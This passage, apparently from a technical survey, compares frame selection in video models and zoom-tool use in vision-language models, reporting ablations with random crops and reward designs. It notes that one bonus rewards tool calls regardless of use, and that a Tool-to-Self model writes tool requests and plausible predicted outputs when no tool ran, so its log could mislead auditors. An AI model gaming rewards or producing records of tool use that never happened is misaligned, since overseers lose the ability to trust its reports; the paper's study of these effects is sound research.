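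This selector also starts from relevance labels. Chang and colleagues call them human annotations in the main text, but report in the appendix that GPT-4o produced them. In the second stage, which they call Bayesian GRPO, the selector draws eight sets of frames for each question. The reward for a set is the log-probability that a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigns to the correct answer when given those frames. A probability of 0.8 gives a reward of −0.22, and 0.2 gives −1.61.

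The method is Bayesian in that the label-trained selector serves as a prior, and a penalty of strength β keeps the new selector close to it. If training were perfect, the probability of choosing a set *z* would be proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{prior}}(z) \cdot P(\text{correct answer} \mid z)^{1/\beta}$$

With the paper's value of β = 0.2, the exponent is 5, so a set of frames that makes the correct answer twice as probable becomes 32 times as likely relative to the prior. In practice, GRPO rescales the rewards, so the factor of 32 is only a guide.

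Whether further training improved the selector depended on the reward. After training on labels alone, the selector scored 58.5% on Video-MME with eight frames. The log-probability reward raised this to 61.5%, while a reward for correct answers lowered it to 57.3%. If the answering model is right with all eight sets of frames, a correctness reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, whereas log-probabilities still differ between sets. The log-probability reward has a drawback on easy questions. If all eight sets give the correct answer a probability between 0.97 and 0.98, dividing by the standard deviation makes those trivial differences count as much as a spread from 0.2 to 0.8.

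Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 52.6% on Video-MME and 56.1% on MLVU with eight evenly spaced frames. With eight frames chosen by Chang and colleagues' selector, it scored 61.5% and 66.1%, slightly better than the 60.5% and 62.2% it scored with 32 evenly spaced frames.

K-frames gained less than Chang and colleagues' selector, especially on long videos. With eight frames, it beat uniform sampling by 7.2 points on the short videos in Video-MME but by only 1.0 on the long ones. Chang and colleagues' selector gained 9.5 points on the short videos and 7.2 on the long ones. This may be partly because the two methods start from different candidate frames. Chang and colleagues' selector scores one frame per second, but K-frames starts from 256 frames, which are 14 seconds apart in an hour-long video. A five-second event has about a 36% chance of appearing in those frames, and K-frames can't select it if it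 doesn't.

### A model that requests more frames

A separate selector chooses frames before the answering model has processed any of the video. In VideoBrain, which Zou and colleagues built from Qwen3-VL-8B, the answering model chooses frames itself while working out its answer. It starts with 16 evenly spaced frames, describes them, and then either answers or calls one of two tools.

- The search tool takes an interval and a short text query, and returns the four frames that best match the query.
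- The uniform tool takes only an interval and returns eight evenly spaced frames from it.

The model can continue for up to five rounds. In one example, the video has more than 209,000 frames, and the question is what colour jacket a woman named Sophia wears when she "sees the crane status". The model searches the whole video for "crane status" and gets back a sign next to what might be a building crane, along with several pictures of birds. It then requests eight frames from the same part of the video, sees Sophia in a car in a pink jacket, and correctly answers "Pink".

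Zou and colleagues wanted the model to request frames only when it needed them. They gave each training question to the untrained model, with just the 16 starting frames, and to a much larger teacher model with both tools. If both were right, the question is "direct". If only the teacher was right, and it used no tools, the question is "adaptive". If the untrained model was wrong and the teacher either needed tools or failed too, the question is "active". GRPO then adds a bonus according to type:

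| What the model did | Bonus on a direct question | Bonus on an adaptive question | Bonus on an active question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly without tools | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Answered correctly after a tool call | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answered wrongly after a tool call | none | none | 0.2 |

A wrong answer without tools earns no bonus. A correct answer earns up to 1 point on top of the bonus, and a well-formed output earns 0.05.

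The model doesn't know a question's type, so it can't collect every bonus by always calling tools. But on an active question, the bonus rewards the call itself. Suppose the model would be right half the time with or without the new frames. Excluding the format point, its average reward would be 0.5 if it answered immediately and 0.85 if it called a tool first and ignored the result. The tool bonuses for cropping have the same weakness, but here it is limited to questions that the untrained model got wrong.

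VideoBrain scored 41.3% on LVBench with an average of 21.6 frames, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32.3% with 32 evenly spaced frames. On the long videos in Video-MME, VideoBrain scored 49.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 45.6%. VideoBrain used fewer frames in both cases, so the comparison seems to give uniform sampling an advantage.

Even so, better frames may not account for all of the gain. On Video-MME's short videos, VideoBrain used an average of 17.2 frames, including the 16 it started with. Since each tool call returns at least four frames, it called a tool on at most about 30% of those questions. It still scored 71.6%, compared with 69.2% for the base model with 32 frames. Part of that improvement probably comes from training the model to reason before it answers.

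VideoBrain's LongVideoBench result is hard to interpret. VideoBrain scored 53.3% and its baseline 45.2%, but Chang and colleagues got 58.9% from the same base model with the same number of evenly spaced frames. The two teams must have evaluated the model differently.

Zou and colleagues also examined 70 wrong answers that followed a tool call. They attributed 54% to imprecise requests, such as an interval that left out the relevant frame or a search query with too many words. Another 20% were visual hallucinations.

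### Coverage against detail

In *Beyond Frame Selection*, Huang, Asano and Satoh (2026) argue that all such methods are limited because each produces a single set of frames. A set that covers the whole video has little room for detail, while one that concentrates on a single moment loses the context. If a set combines the two, the decisive frames may get lost among the others.

VideoRouter builds two sets of frames. The global set has a representative frame from each part of the video, and the local set has frames from the segments that best match the question. The same model answers once from each set, then rates how well each set supports its answer. The system keeps the better-supported answer. If the ratings don't decide between the two, the model answers again using both sets together.

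They tried this with six models, and all six scored higher on Video-MME with the global set and higher on LongVideoBench with the local set. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, scored 63.3% on Video-MME with the global set and 58.4% with the local set, but on LongVideoBench it scored 58.8% with the global set and 61.1% with the local set. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' account of the two benchmarks and is good evidence that no fixed balance suits every question.

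VideoRouter's choice between the two answers scored 65.9% and 65.4%. Perfect choices would have scored 72.0% and 72.8%, though those figures are somewhat inflated because two attempts at a multiple-choice question produce more lucky guesses than one. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether decisive frames are overlooked in a mixed set, which is a separate issue from whether different questions need different frames.

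### What the records show

The methods leave different records behind.

| Method | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|
| FOCUS | Match scores for the sampled frames, with a mean and an uncertainty for each clip |
| Greedy selection | Each frame's relevance and the coverage it added when chosen |
| K-frames | Time intervals, priority tags and written reasons |
| Bayesian GRPO | A score for every candidate frame |
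| VideoBrain | Reasoning text, intervals, search queries and the frames returned in each round |

VideoBrain's record is the easiest to follow. In the Sophia example, it shows that the search confused cranes the birds with cranes the machines, and that no frame showed Sophia looking at a crane. The model wrote that she was "likely in the car when she sees the cranes". Its answer was correct, but it was a guess about timing, and a list of frame scores would not have revealed that.

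Scores are more exact and easier to misread. FOCUS, the greedy method and the two trained selectors all use one network to score or pick the frames and another to answer the question. The answering model receives the chosen frames without their scores. A high score from FOCUS means that BLIP rated the frame a good match for the question, but the Video-MME result for the best-matching frames shows that a good match can be far from useful.

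A selector trained on the answering model's probabilities comes closer to measuring usefulness, but its reward applies to a whole set of frames. Every frame in a successful set gets credit, just as every token does in a successful rollout. Frames that don't help should lose this advantage over many examples, but two frames that show the same thing can both keep high scores when the answering model needs only one. Chang and colleagues trained a second selector with rewards from InternVL-3-8B and tested both selectors with that model. Given eight frames, it scored 62.4% on Video-MME with either selector. A selector is more practical if it can serve several models, as this result suggests it can. But its scores for a video would be the same whichever model answered, so they can't show which frames a particular model used.

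The written reasons in K-frames have the same limitation. For a question about the colour of a car, the selector picked one clip with the reason "black funeral car driving" and another of a man walking beside the car. The answering model never receives these reasons. If it answers "black", it may have looked at the car, or it may have recognised a funeral and relied on most funeral cars being black.

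Separate selectors do have the same advantage for auditing as Seeker's crops. The answering model never receives the rest of the video, so any visual evidence it used must be in the chosen frames. An auditor can remove or replace these one at a time to see whether the answer changes. With VideoBrain, the auditor also has to include the 16 starting frames, because the model may have found its answer there before it searched.

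## Comparing accuracy with and without the zoom tool

The simplest test of a zoom tool is to give a model the same questions with and without the tool. Both runs must use the same trained model. DeepEyes beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, by about six points on HR-Bench 4K, but that difference includes the effect of everything DeepEyes learned in training, some of which may have nothing to do with cropping.

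In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test repeatedly during the training of two models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did. Both models were trained with GRPO on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested each model at 21 checkpoints, including the starting point, on six benchmarks: V\*Bench, the two versions of HR-Bench, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe. The prompt describes the tool only in the run with the tool, where the model decides whether to call it.

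### How much of the improvement needs the tool

Their framework, called MED (Measure, Explain, Diagnose), starts from the gap between the two scores. If Acc<sub>w</sub>(*t*) is the accuracy with the tool after *t* training steps and Acc<sub>wo</sub>(*t*) the accuracy without it, the gap *G*(*t*) is the first minus the second, and

$$Acc_{w}(t) - Acc_{w}(0) = \left[Acc_{wo}(t) - Acc_{wo}(0)\right] + \left[G(t) - G(0)\right]$$

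The first bracket is the tool-free change, which measures what the model learned that helps it even without the tool. The second is the tool-induced change, which shows whether the advantage of having the tool grew or shrank.

| Average over six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool, before and after training | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
| With the tool, before and after training | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
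| Tool-free change | +15.0 | +16.3 |
| Tool-induced change | +8.4 | −3.3 |

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 6.4 points lower with the zoom tool than without it. Training turned this deficit into an advantage of 2.0 points. Qwen3-VL started with an advantage of 8.2 points, which shrank to 4.9 because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

Ma and colleagues summarize the whole run in one number, the tool share. They add up the absolute size of each change over all the checkpoints, then divide the tool-induced total by the sum of the two totals. The tool share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL (95% interval about 0.20 to 0.41) and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL (about 0.10 to 0.31). They first scale each benchmark by its largest change, so the shares can't be calculated directly from the table. They conclude that most of what the models learned was a general improvement that doesn't depend on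 the tool.

The tool-induced change for Qwen3-VL was negative, so its share of 0.22 doesn't mean that better use of the tool supplied 22% of its improvement. The tool was still useful despite the low share, since Qwen3-VL gained 4.9 points from it at the end of training. The share covers only what changed after this training began, and Qwen3-VL had already learned to crop by then.

The models evidently didn't need practice with the tool to improve at answering without it. Ma and colleagues trained both models again with the same procedure but no tool. Tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. For Qwen3-VL the scores were 67.8% and 68.1%. (The scores for the tool-trained versions differ slightly from those in the table, which come from a separate calculation.)

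The same control gives a rough estimate of the tool's overall effect on accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% when it never had the tool and 65.4% when it had the tool in both training and testing, a difference well within the margin of error. For Qwen3-VL the difference was 6.4 points, less than the 8.2 points the tool added before this training.

How researchers take the tool away also affects the result. Ma and colleagues tried leaving the tool's description in the prompt while forbidding the untrained models to call it. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6%. It scored 42.2% with a working tool, so nearly all of its initial loss appears as soon as the prompt describes a tool. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 40.0%, and against that lower baseline the tool would seem to add 21.2 points instead of 8.2. Ma and colleagues therefore remove the description as well, which seems fairer.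 Ebouky and colleagues prevented GazeVLM from writing look blocks, a habit that training had built in, so part of the drop they measured may also come from the blocking itself.

### Repairs and breakages

The two scores can be close even when many answers change from wrong to right and many others from right to wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore sort the questions on which the two runs give different results by whether the model called the tool.

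Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. With it, the following answers change:

| | Model called the tool | Model did not call it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the tool, right with it | 12 | 1 |
| Right without the tool, wrong with it | 5 | 1 |

The net gain is 12 + 1 − 5 − 1 = 7, so the model now answers 67 correctly. Ma and colleagues call the 12 wrong answers corrected with a tool call "call gain" and the 5 right answers made wrong with one "call harm". An answer can also change without a call, because the prompt now includes a description of the tool, called a schema. They call the one correction of this kind "schema gain" and the one new error "schema harm".

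Each of the four numbers is also a product of three factors. Suppose the model called the tool on 30 of the 40 questions it had failed. The 12 repairs per 100 questions are 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.40, where the factors are, in order, the share of all questions that the model had failed, how often it called the tool on those, and how often such a call led to a correct answer. If it also called the tool on 25 of the 60 questions it could already answer, the 5 breakages are about 0.60 × 0.42 × 0.20, where the last factor is how often such a call led to a wrong answer. The factors make it possible to measure separately whether the model has learned when to call the tool and whether it has learned to use it well.

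In the real models, training mainly reduced breakages. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer without it, its final answer was wrong 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, this rate fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. The rate of repairs changed little. When the models called the tool on a question they failed without it, Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly 9.7% of the time before training and 13.2% afterwards, and Qwen3-VL did so 41.1% and 36.6% of the time. For both models, the 95% intervals for the repair rates before and after training overlap.

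These repair rates can understate the trained models' progress. As a model gets better without the tool, the questions it still fails are harder, so its repair rate could stay constant even if its cropping improved. Ma and colleagues also tracked the questions that each model had failed at the start, and found that calls led to correct answers on them much more often after training. But by then the model had learned to answer many of these questions without the tool, and calls helped little more than before on those it still couldn't answer alone. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learn to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than master it.

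A bonus for using the tool did little to change this. Adding 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that involved a call made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often, whether or not it needed help with the question, so repairs and breakages both increased. Qwen3-VL behaved much the same with or without the bonus.

We learn more about individual answers by counting repairs and breakages than from an average, but we still can't establish which crops mattered. In the invented example, 32 correct answers came with a crop. Of these, 12 were repairs and 20 were right in both runs. Those 20 could have come from either the crop or the full image. The 12 repairs are more likely to have depended on the crop, but the run with the tool also had a different prompt and a longer chain of reasoning, either of which could have changed an answer. We would know even less from the net gain of 7 alone, since 30 repairs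 and 23 breakages would have produced the same figure.

### What the crops behind the repairs looked like

Ma and colleagues collected all 269 repairs that followed a call at the final checkpoint. Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro examined the crops and labeled whether each call had helped. A repair passed only if the students and Gemini both labeled the call as helpful. For Qwen3-VL, 174 of 187 repairs (93.0%) passed, compared with 52 of 82 (63.4%) for Qwen2.5-VL.

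In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this measures how plausible the crops are. It is more informative than usual because every answer in the sample was wrong without the tool, so a relevant crop is the most natural explanation for the change. But more than a third of Qwen2.5-VL's repairs came with a crop that the judges did not agree was helpful, which suggests that answers sometimes change for other reasons.

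They also examined the 370 questions on three of the benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with it. The model had called the tool on only 99 of these questions. Two of the researchers labelled all 99 and a random 100 of the rest.

- In 82 of the 100 cases without a call, they judged that the model should have called the tool.
- In 52 of the 99 cases with a call, the crop was wrong.
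- In 37 of those 99, the crop contained enough for a person to answer, but the model still answered wrongly.
- In the other 10, the crop was in the right place but the target was still too small or unclear.

More calls would probably not have corrected most of the 82, since only 13.2% of the trained model's calls on failed questions led to a correct answer. The 37 cases are the most troubling for an auditor, because all of them would have passed a check that the box covered the target, even though the answer was wrong.

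### A second look without a crop

Calling a tool also gives the model another chance to process the question. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal et al., 2026) tested whether that alone could explain the gains. Its benchmark, MIMO-Bench, uses crowded scenes in which the average target is surrounded by about 48 other objects of the same kind. A question might be about one bottle, which the model has to identify by the colour of its handle and its position on a rack.

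Mundra and colleagues gave seven models 800 multiple-choice questions about the attributes of such objects. In a first call, the model received the whole image and named the region it needed. In a second call, it received only that crop and the question. None of the models had special training for this procedure, but all seven did better with it than when they answered directly from the whole image. For six of the models, the researchers then ran a control in which the model received the whole image again in the second call instead of the crop.

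| Model | Gain with its own crop | Gain with the whole image again |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | +16.9 | −1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +11.8 | +3.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | +5.5 | +2.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Average | +6.4 | +1.3 |

Mundra and colleagues conclude that a second call alone doesn't account for the gains. This is convincing for the two 14B models. For the other four, the average gain was 2.5 points with the crop and 1.4 without it, a difference of about nine questions out of 800. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the whole image did slightly better than the crop.

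Ma and colleagues found that the tool added 8.2 points for the same version of Qwen3-VL before training. Differences in the images probably explain much of the contrast. MIMO-Bench images are at most about 2,500 pixels wide, so shrinking them destroys less detail than shrinking an 8K photograph. MIMO-Bench is hard because the model has to pick out the right object, and a model that can't do that will also crop the wrong one.

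Two further controls used crops that the models had not chosen. Crops of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at a fixed or random position, raised accuracy by only about one point. Crops of 512 by 512 pixels lowered it by 5.3 points at a fixed position and 8.7 at a random one, because they missed the target more often. Cropping alone therefore doesn't help much. When the target was outside the crop, the models were still right 31 to 34% of the time, about what they would have scored by always picking the most common answer for each type of question. With the whole image they averaged only 39%, so on this benchmark a correct answer after a crop is weak evidence that the crop showed the target.

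Accuracy averaged 48.6% when the overlap between the model's own crop and the target box was above three quarters, and 38.6% when it was below one quarter. Mundra and colleagues treat this only as an association. A question may identify its target by the objects around it, so the crop that fits the target most closely isn't always the most useful.

### Training the benefit of zooming into the model

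If much of the improvement survives without the tool, a model might learn to do without it altogether. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, use crops only to prepare the training data, a method they call region-to-image distillation:

1. A program finds objects in an image and keeps boxes that cover less than about a tenth of it.
2. A strong "teacher" model receives only the enlarged crop and writes questions about its details.
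3. Teacher models answer each question several times, again from the crop alone. The question stays in the data only if they largely agree.
4. The smaller "student" model receives the whole image, with the box drawn on it and a note that the question concerns that area. Reinforcement learning rewards it for giving the teachers' answer.

After training on 74,000 such questions, the student answers from the whole image in one pass, with no box and no tool. Wei and colleagues regard the box as privileged information, a hint available only in training. They hope it teaches the model to pick small details out of a large image, and that the model will still do so without the hint.

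ZoomBench is a set of 845 questions about small details, each paired with the relevant crop. Researchers can score a model on the whole image and again on the crop. The difference, called the zooming gap, measures how much accuracy the model loses by having to find the evidence itself. Unlike a test with a zoom tool, this measure doesn't depend on whether the model chooses good crops.

In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) withdrew the tools gradually. They first repeated the comparison from MED, using the training settings of DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes. The advantage of having tools peaked at 6.4 points after 125 steps and then fell to 3.6, while the overall score kept rising. They suspected that the model was learning to do part of the tools' work itself, and they looked for the questions on which it could do so.

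Cui and colleagues run the tool on the shrunken image that the model's encoder receives, instead of on the original file. If the tool's output still leads to the right answer, the evidence survived the shrinking, and the tool only helped to locate or read it. They call such questions computation-bound. Otherwise the question is information-bound, because the tool supplied detail that the model never had. They then compared a model trained with tools to one trained without them, giving neither model tools during the test. Of the computation-bound questions that tools could correct, the tool-trained model solved up to 19% that the other model failed. For information-bound questions, the figure was about 2%, no more than noise. The boundary between the two types of question was at a target size of about one encoder patch.

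A question about the street sign in the 8,000-pixel photograph is information-bound because the shrunken image lacks the detail needed to read the sign, and training can't fix that. Sending the image at a higher resolution could. When Cui and colleagues did this for information-bound questions, the model learned to answer them almost as well as other questions.

Tool-to-Self builds on this with three tools: a text reader, a chart reader, and an object detector that returns crops. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model receives the real tool's output on every call. The share of calls where it does falls to zero over the first 500 of 600 steps. On the other calls, the model has to write down what it expects the tool to return and reason from that. The real tool still runs, but its output is hidden from the model, and the reward includes a term for how closely the prediction matches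 that output. A further term pushes the model to continue as it would have if it had received the real output.

Cui and colleagues evaluated all these models themselves, and DeepEyes scores lower here than in its own paper.

| Model | Zooms when answering | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | No | 78.5 | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| DeepEyes | Yes | 84.3 | 73.9 | 69.8 |
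| Mini-o3 | Yes | 88.2 | 75.5 | 68.5 |
| Region-to-image distillation, 7B | No | 88.0 | 75.4 | 72.9 |
| Tool-to-Self, 7B | No | 85.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 |

On these benchmarks, the models that no longer zoom do about as well as those that do, and Tool-to-Self answers 3.6 times as fast as it would with tools. But on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, the distilled model scored 71.4%, while the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.5%. Cui and colleagues report that Tool-to-Self beats ordinary GRPO by 11.9 points on V\*Bench, but their GRPO baseline scored 73.3%, which is below the untrained model. Tool-to-Self beats the untrained model by 6.7 points.

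Both methods make the model harder to audit. The distilled model answers without requesting a region, so an auditor has no box to check or crop to replace. Late in Tool-to-Self training, the model kept writing tool requests after the tools had stopped returning anything, and followed them with its own predictions of the results. These predictions matched the real outputs fairly well, with an average similarity of 0.78 out of 1. The model's log could therefore mislead an auditor by showing a request, a believable observation and a correct answer when no tool had run. To rule that out, an auditor needs a record from the tool program as well as the model's text.

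## Replacing the crop a model asked for

Comparing accuracy with and without the zoom tool can't isolate the effect of the crops. Researchers can better isolate it by letting the model request a crop and then returning something else. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, did this with six models, replacing first every crop in a rollout and then one crop at a time.

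### Two ways a call can change an answer

One of their test questions asks whether a glove is made of rubber, cotton, Kevlar or leather. DeepEyes wrote that rubber is common in gloves for food preparation and requested a crop to confirm it. The researchers returned a rectangle of random coloured pixels instead. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material" and answered rubber.

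Wang and colleagues describe what can happen in such a rollout with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. The image and question lead to a tool call *T*, the call determines the observation *O*, and the model produces the answer *Y* from all of these. There are three routes to the answer:

- The model can answer from the full image and the question, as it would without a tool.
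- The crop can inform the answer, along the path *T* → *O* → *Y*.
- The act of calling can shift the answer whatever comes back, along the shortcut *T* → *Y*. A model that has just written that it will zoom in to confirm rubber may become surer of rubber.

In the glove rollout the crop contained no glove, so the support for "rubber" must have come from the full image or the shortcut.

### Three interventions

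Wang and colleagues intervene on this graph at three levels.

- They turn the tool off by replacing the model's instructions with a short prompt that mentions no tool. This is essentially the comparison that Ma and colleagues repeated during training.
- They replace every crop while the rollout is running. The model requests a box as usual but receives a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same image. It can react by asking again, so its later calls may change too.
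- They replace one crop and keep everything before it fixed, including the call that requested it.

Swapping the images in a recorded rollout is unreliable for the second of these, because the recorded reasoning already describes what the real crops showed. If the reasoning includes a description of the glove's rubbery texture, the model can answer from that description without the original image.

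### Accuracy with random crops

The table gives accuracy on V\*Bench, where one question is worth about half a point. The limit was 12 calls per rollout.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Calls per question, real → random | Reached the limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0% |
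| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 → 6.5 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 | 84.8% |

The tool added nothing to DeepEyes's score, and replacing its crops with random ones changed the score by one question. Since DeepEyes called the tool about once per question, its answers on this benchmark can rarely have depended on the crops.

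Thyme's result looks similar but is much less informative. Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen by more than about ten points, even if every answer that followed a crop had depended on that crop.

Pixel Reasoner answered only about four fewer questions correctly on this benchmark, but its accuracy on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of 1,919 questions about high-resolution photographs, fell from 64.4% to 49.3%. How much a model relies on its crops may therefore depend on the benchmark.

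Mini-o3's score fell by 64.2 points, but this drop may overstate how much it relies on its crops. Its text often included a remark that a crop didn't match the request, and it then repeated the request until it ran out of calls. A rollout that ended without an answer counted as wrong.

To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues repeated the test, but when a rollout reached the limit, they told the model that it had no calls left and must answer immediately. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.4% to 73.0% and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 38.2% to 69.6%, so unfinished rollouts accounted for most of their losses. Mini-o3's score rose only from 23.6% to 36.6%.

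Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining losses partly to missing visual evidence, while allowing that other reactions may contribute. Missing evidence can explain very little of Mini-o3's loss. Removing the tool entirely lowered its score by 5.5 points, but random crops with a forced answer lowered it by 51.2, even though the full image was in its input throughout. A dozen mismatched crops would also have been unfamiliar input, since Mini-o3's training never went beyond six tool uses per rollout. The test shows that Mini-o3 reacts strongly to what its calls return, but not that most of its correct answers normally come from the crops.

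The type of replacement also matters. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when every crop came back black, about twice its score with random crops. On the glove question, it apologised for a display problem and reasoned from the original image. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can recognise a blank crop as faulty but is misled by plausible ones. However, it scored only 28.8% with random coloured pixels, which are not plausible either. A likelier reason is that black crops prompted fewer repeated requests, since only 26.2% of rollouts reached the limit with black crops, compared with 64.4% with coloured noise.

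### How much one crop contributes

Replacing a single crop avoids the repeated requests, because the researchers measure the model's preference straight after the crop arrives. They add the marker that opens an answer and read the probabilities of the option letters. The lead of the right answer is

$$g = P(\text{right answer}) - P(\text{strongest wrong answer})$$

Suppose that before a call the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and the strongest wrong answer 0.20, so the lead is 0.40. After the real crop the lead is 0.85. If the same call returns a random crop instead, the lead is 0.55. The real crop raised it by 0.45, but an irrelevant one raised it by 0.15, so that part of the rise doesn't depend on what the requested region showed. Visual Evidence Gain is the difference between the two:

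$$(0.85 - 0.40) - (0.55 - 0.40) = 0.30$$

The lead before the call cancels out, leaving 0.85 − 0.55. In practice, Wang and colleagues average over three random crops. The result measures the crop's immediate effect on the model's preference, which might have changed again with further reasoning.

They report this measure on V\*Bench for three models.

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
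| Average rise in the lead after the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Average rise after a random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Average Visual Evidence Gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with a gain within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls made when the lead was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| Average gain on the remaining calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

For DeepEyes, about 87% of the rise also occurs when the crop is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the call itself, but part of it may come from how they measure the starting point. They interrupt a model that was about to request a crop and make it answer, which could artificially lower the initial lead. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem with a similar measure of their own in *When Should a VLM Look?* Visual Evidence Gain avoids the problem by comparing two measurements taken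 after the same call.

Wang and colleagues' description of DeepEyes as "structurally inactive" is slightly too strong. When the lead left room for improvement, its average gain was 0.10, slightly above Mini-o3's. But 73.5% of those calls had a gain within 0.01 of zero and another 7.1% had a gain below −0.05, so the average comes from a small number of crops that helped.

Mini-o3's crops became less useful as a rollout went on. The average gain fell from 0.104 for the first call to 0.011 for the fourth and later calls. On the first call, 11.1% of crops left the lead at least 0.05 lower than a random crop would have, compared with 20.6% on the fourth and later calls.

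### Sorting rollouts into four groups

Wang and colleagues then sort whole rollouts with a fixed set of rules, applied in this order:

1. If the model made no call, the rollout is "no-call".
2. If the lead was above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop had a gain of at least 0.01, it is "calling without looking".
3. If the lead passed 0.95 during the rollout and the model kept calling, or if it reached the call limit, it is "looking without planning".
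4. Any other rollout is "calibrated".

They also divide the tool's effect on accuracy among the groups. A group's contribution is its share of rollouts multiplied by the average difference in accuracy between runs with and without the tool. The table gives each group's share, followed by its contribution in points.

| Model | No-call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
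|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the tool raised accuracy by 36.2 points on the calibrated rollouts. These made up 20.9% of all rollouts, so they added 7.6 points to overall accuracy. Small losses in the other groups reduced the total gain to 6.9 points.

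The "illusion" in the paper's title is that an overall gain makes the tool look useful in general, when most of the gain comes from a minority of rollouts that are calibrated. Qwen3-VL-8B is a clear example. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, 10.1% of its rollouts were calibrated, and they accounted for 4.4 points of its 5.0-point gain.

It describes Mini-o3 poorly. The tool raised accuracy by 7.3 points on Mini-o3's calibrated rollouts, 5.5 on those that called the tool without looking and 5.9 on those that looked without planning. The calibrated group contributes the most mainly because it is the largest, and the gap between 7.3 and 5.5 is only one or two answers. Even the rollouts that supposedly ignored their crops gained. Wang and colleagues explain that the score without the tool comes from a separate run with a different prompt, so an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the crop.

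### What "calling without looking" includes

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of rollouts in this group, but for different reasons. The published counts imply that in about 125 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 135 such rollouts, the lead was already above 0.95 before the first call. The lead can't exceed 1, so no crop could have raised it by more than 0.05. The model may have ignored the crop or checked it and found nothing to correct. It reacts strongly to random crops, so it probably doesn't ignore crops in general. Most of these rollouts are more fairly described as cases where the model requested a crop it didn't need.

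The case against DeepEyes is stronger, because only about 56 of its 139 rollouts in this group began with such a high lead. The other 83 or so had room to improve, but the crop didn't improve them.

A separate check supports the idea that models have often reached an answer before they call the tool. Across DeepEyes, Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, the text before the call contained the final answer in about 58% of rollouts in this group, compared with about 28% of calibrated rollouts.

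The group also includes rollouts in which the crop did harm, because the rule sorts rollouts only by whether any crop helped. The DeepEyes rollout in which the box drifted from a green awning onto something blue would probably be in this group, even though the crop seems to have determined the answer.

The shares also depend on the cutoffs. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 reduces Mini-o3's calibrated share from 45.0% to 33.0%, while raising it to 0.99 increases the share to 52.4%. Sorting a rollout this way requires knowing the right answer, because the lead and the gain both refer to it.

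### What to return instead of the crop

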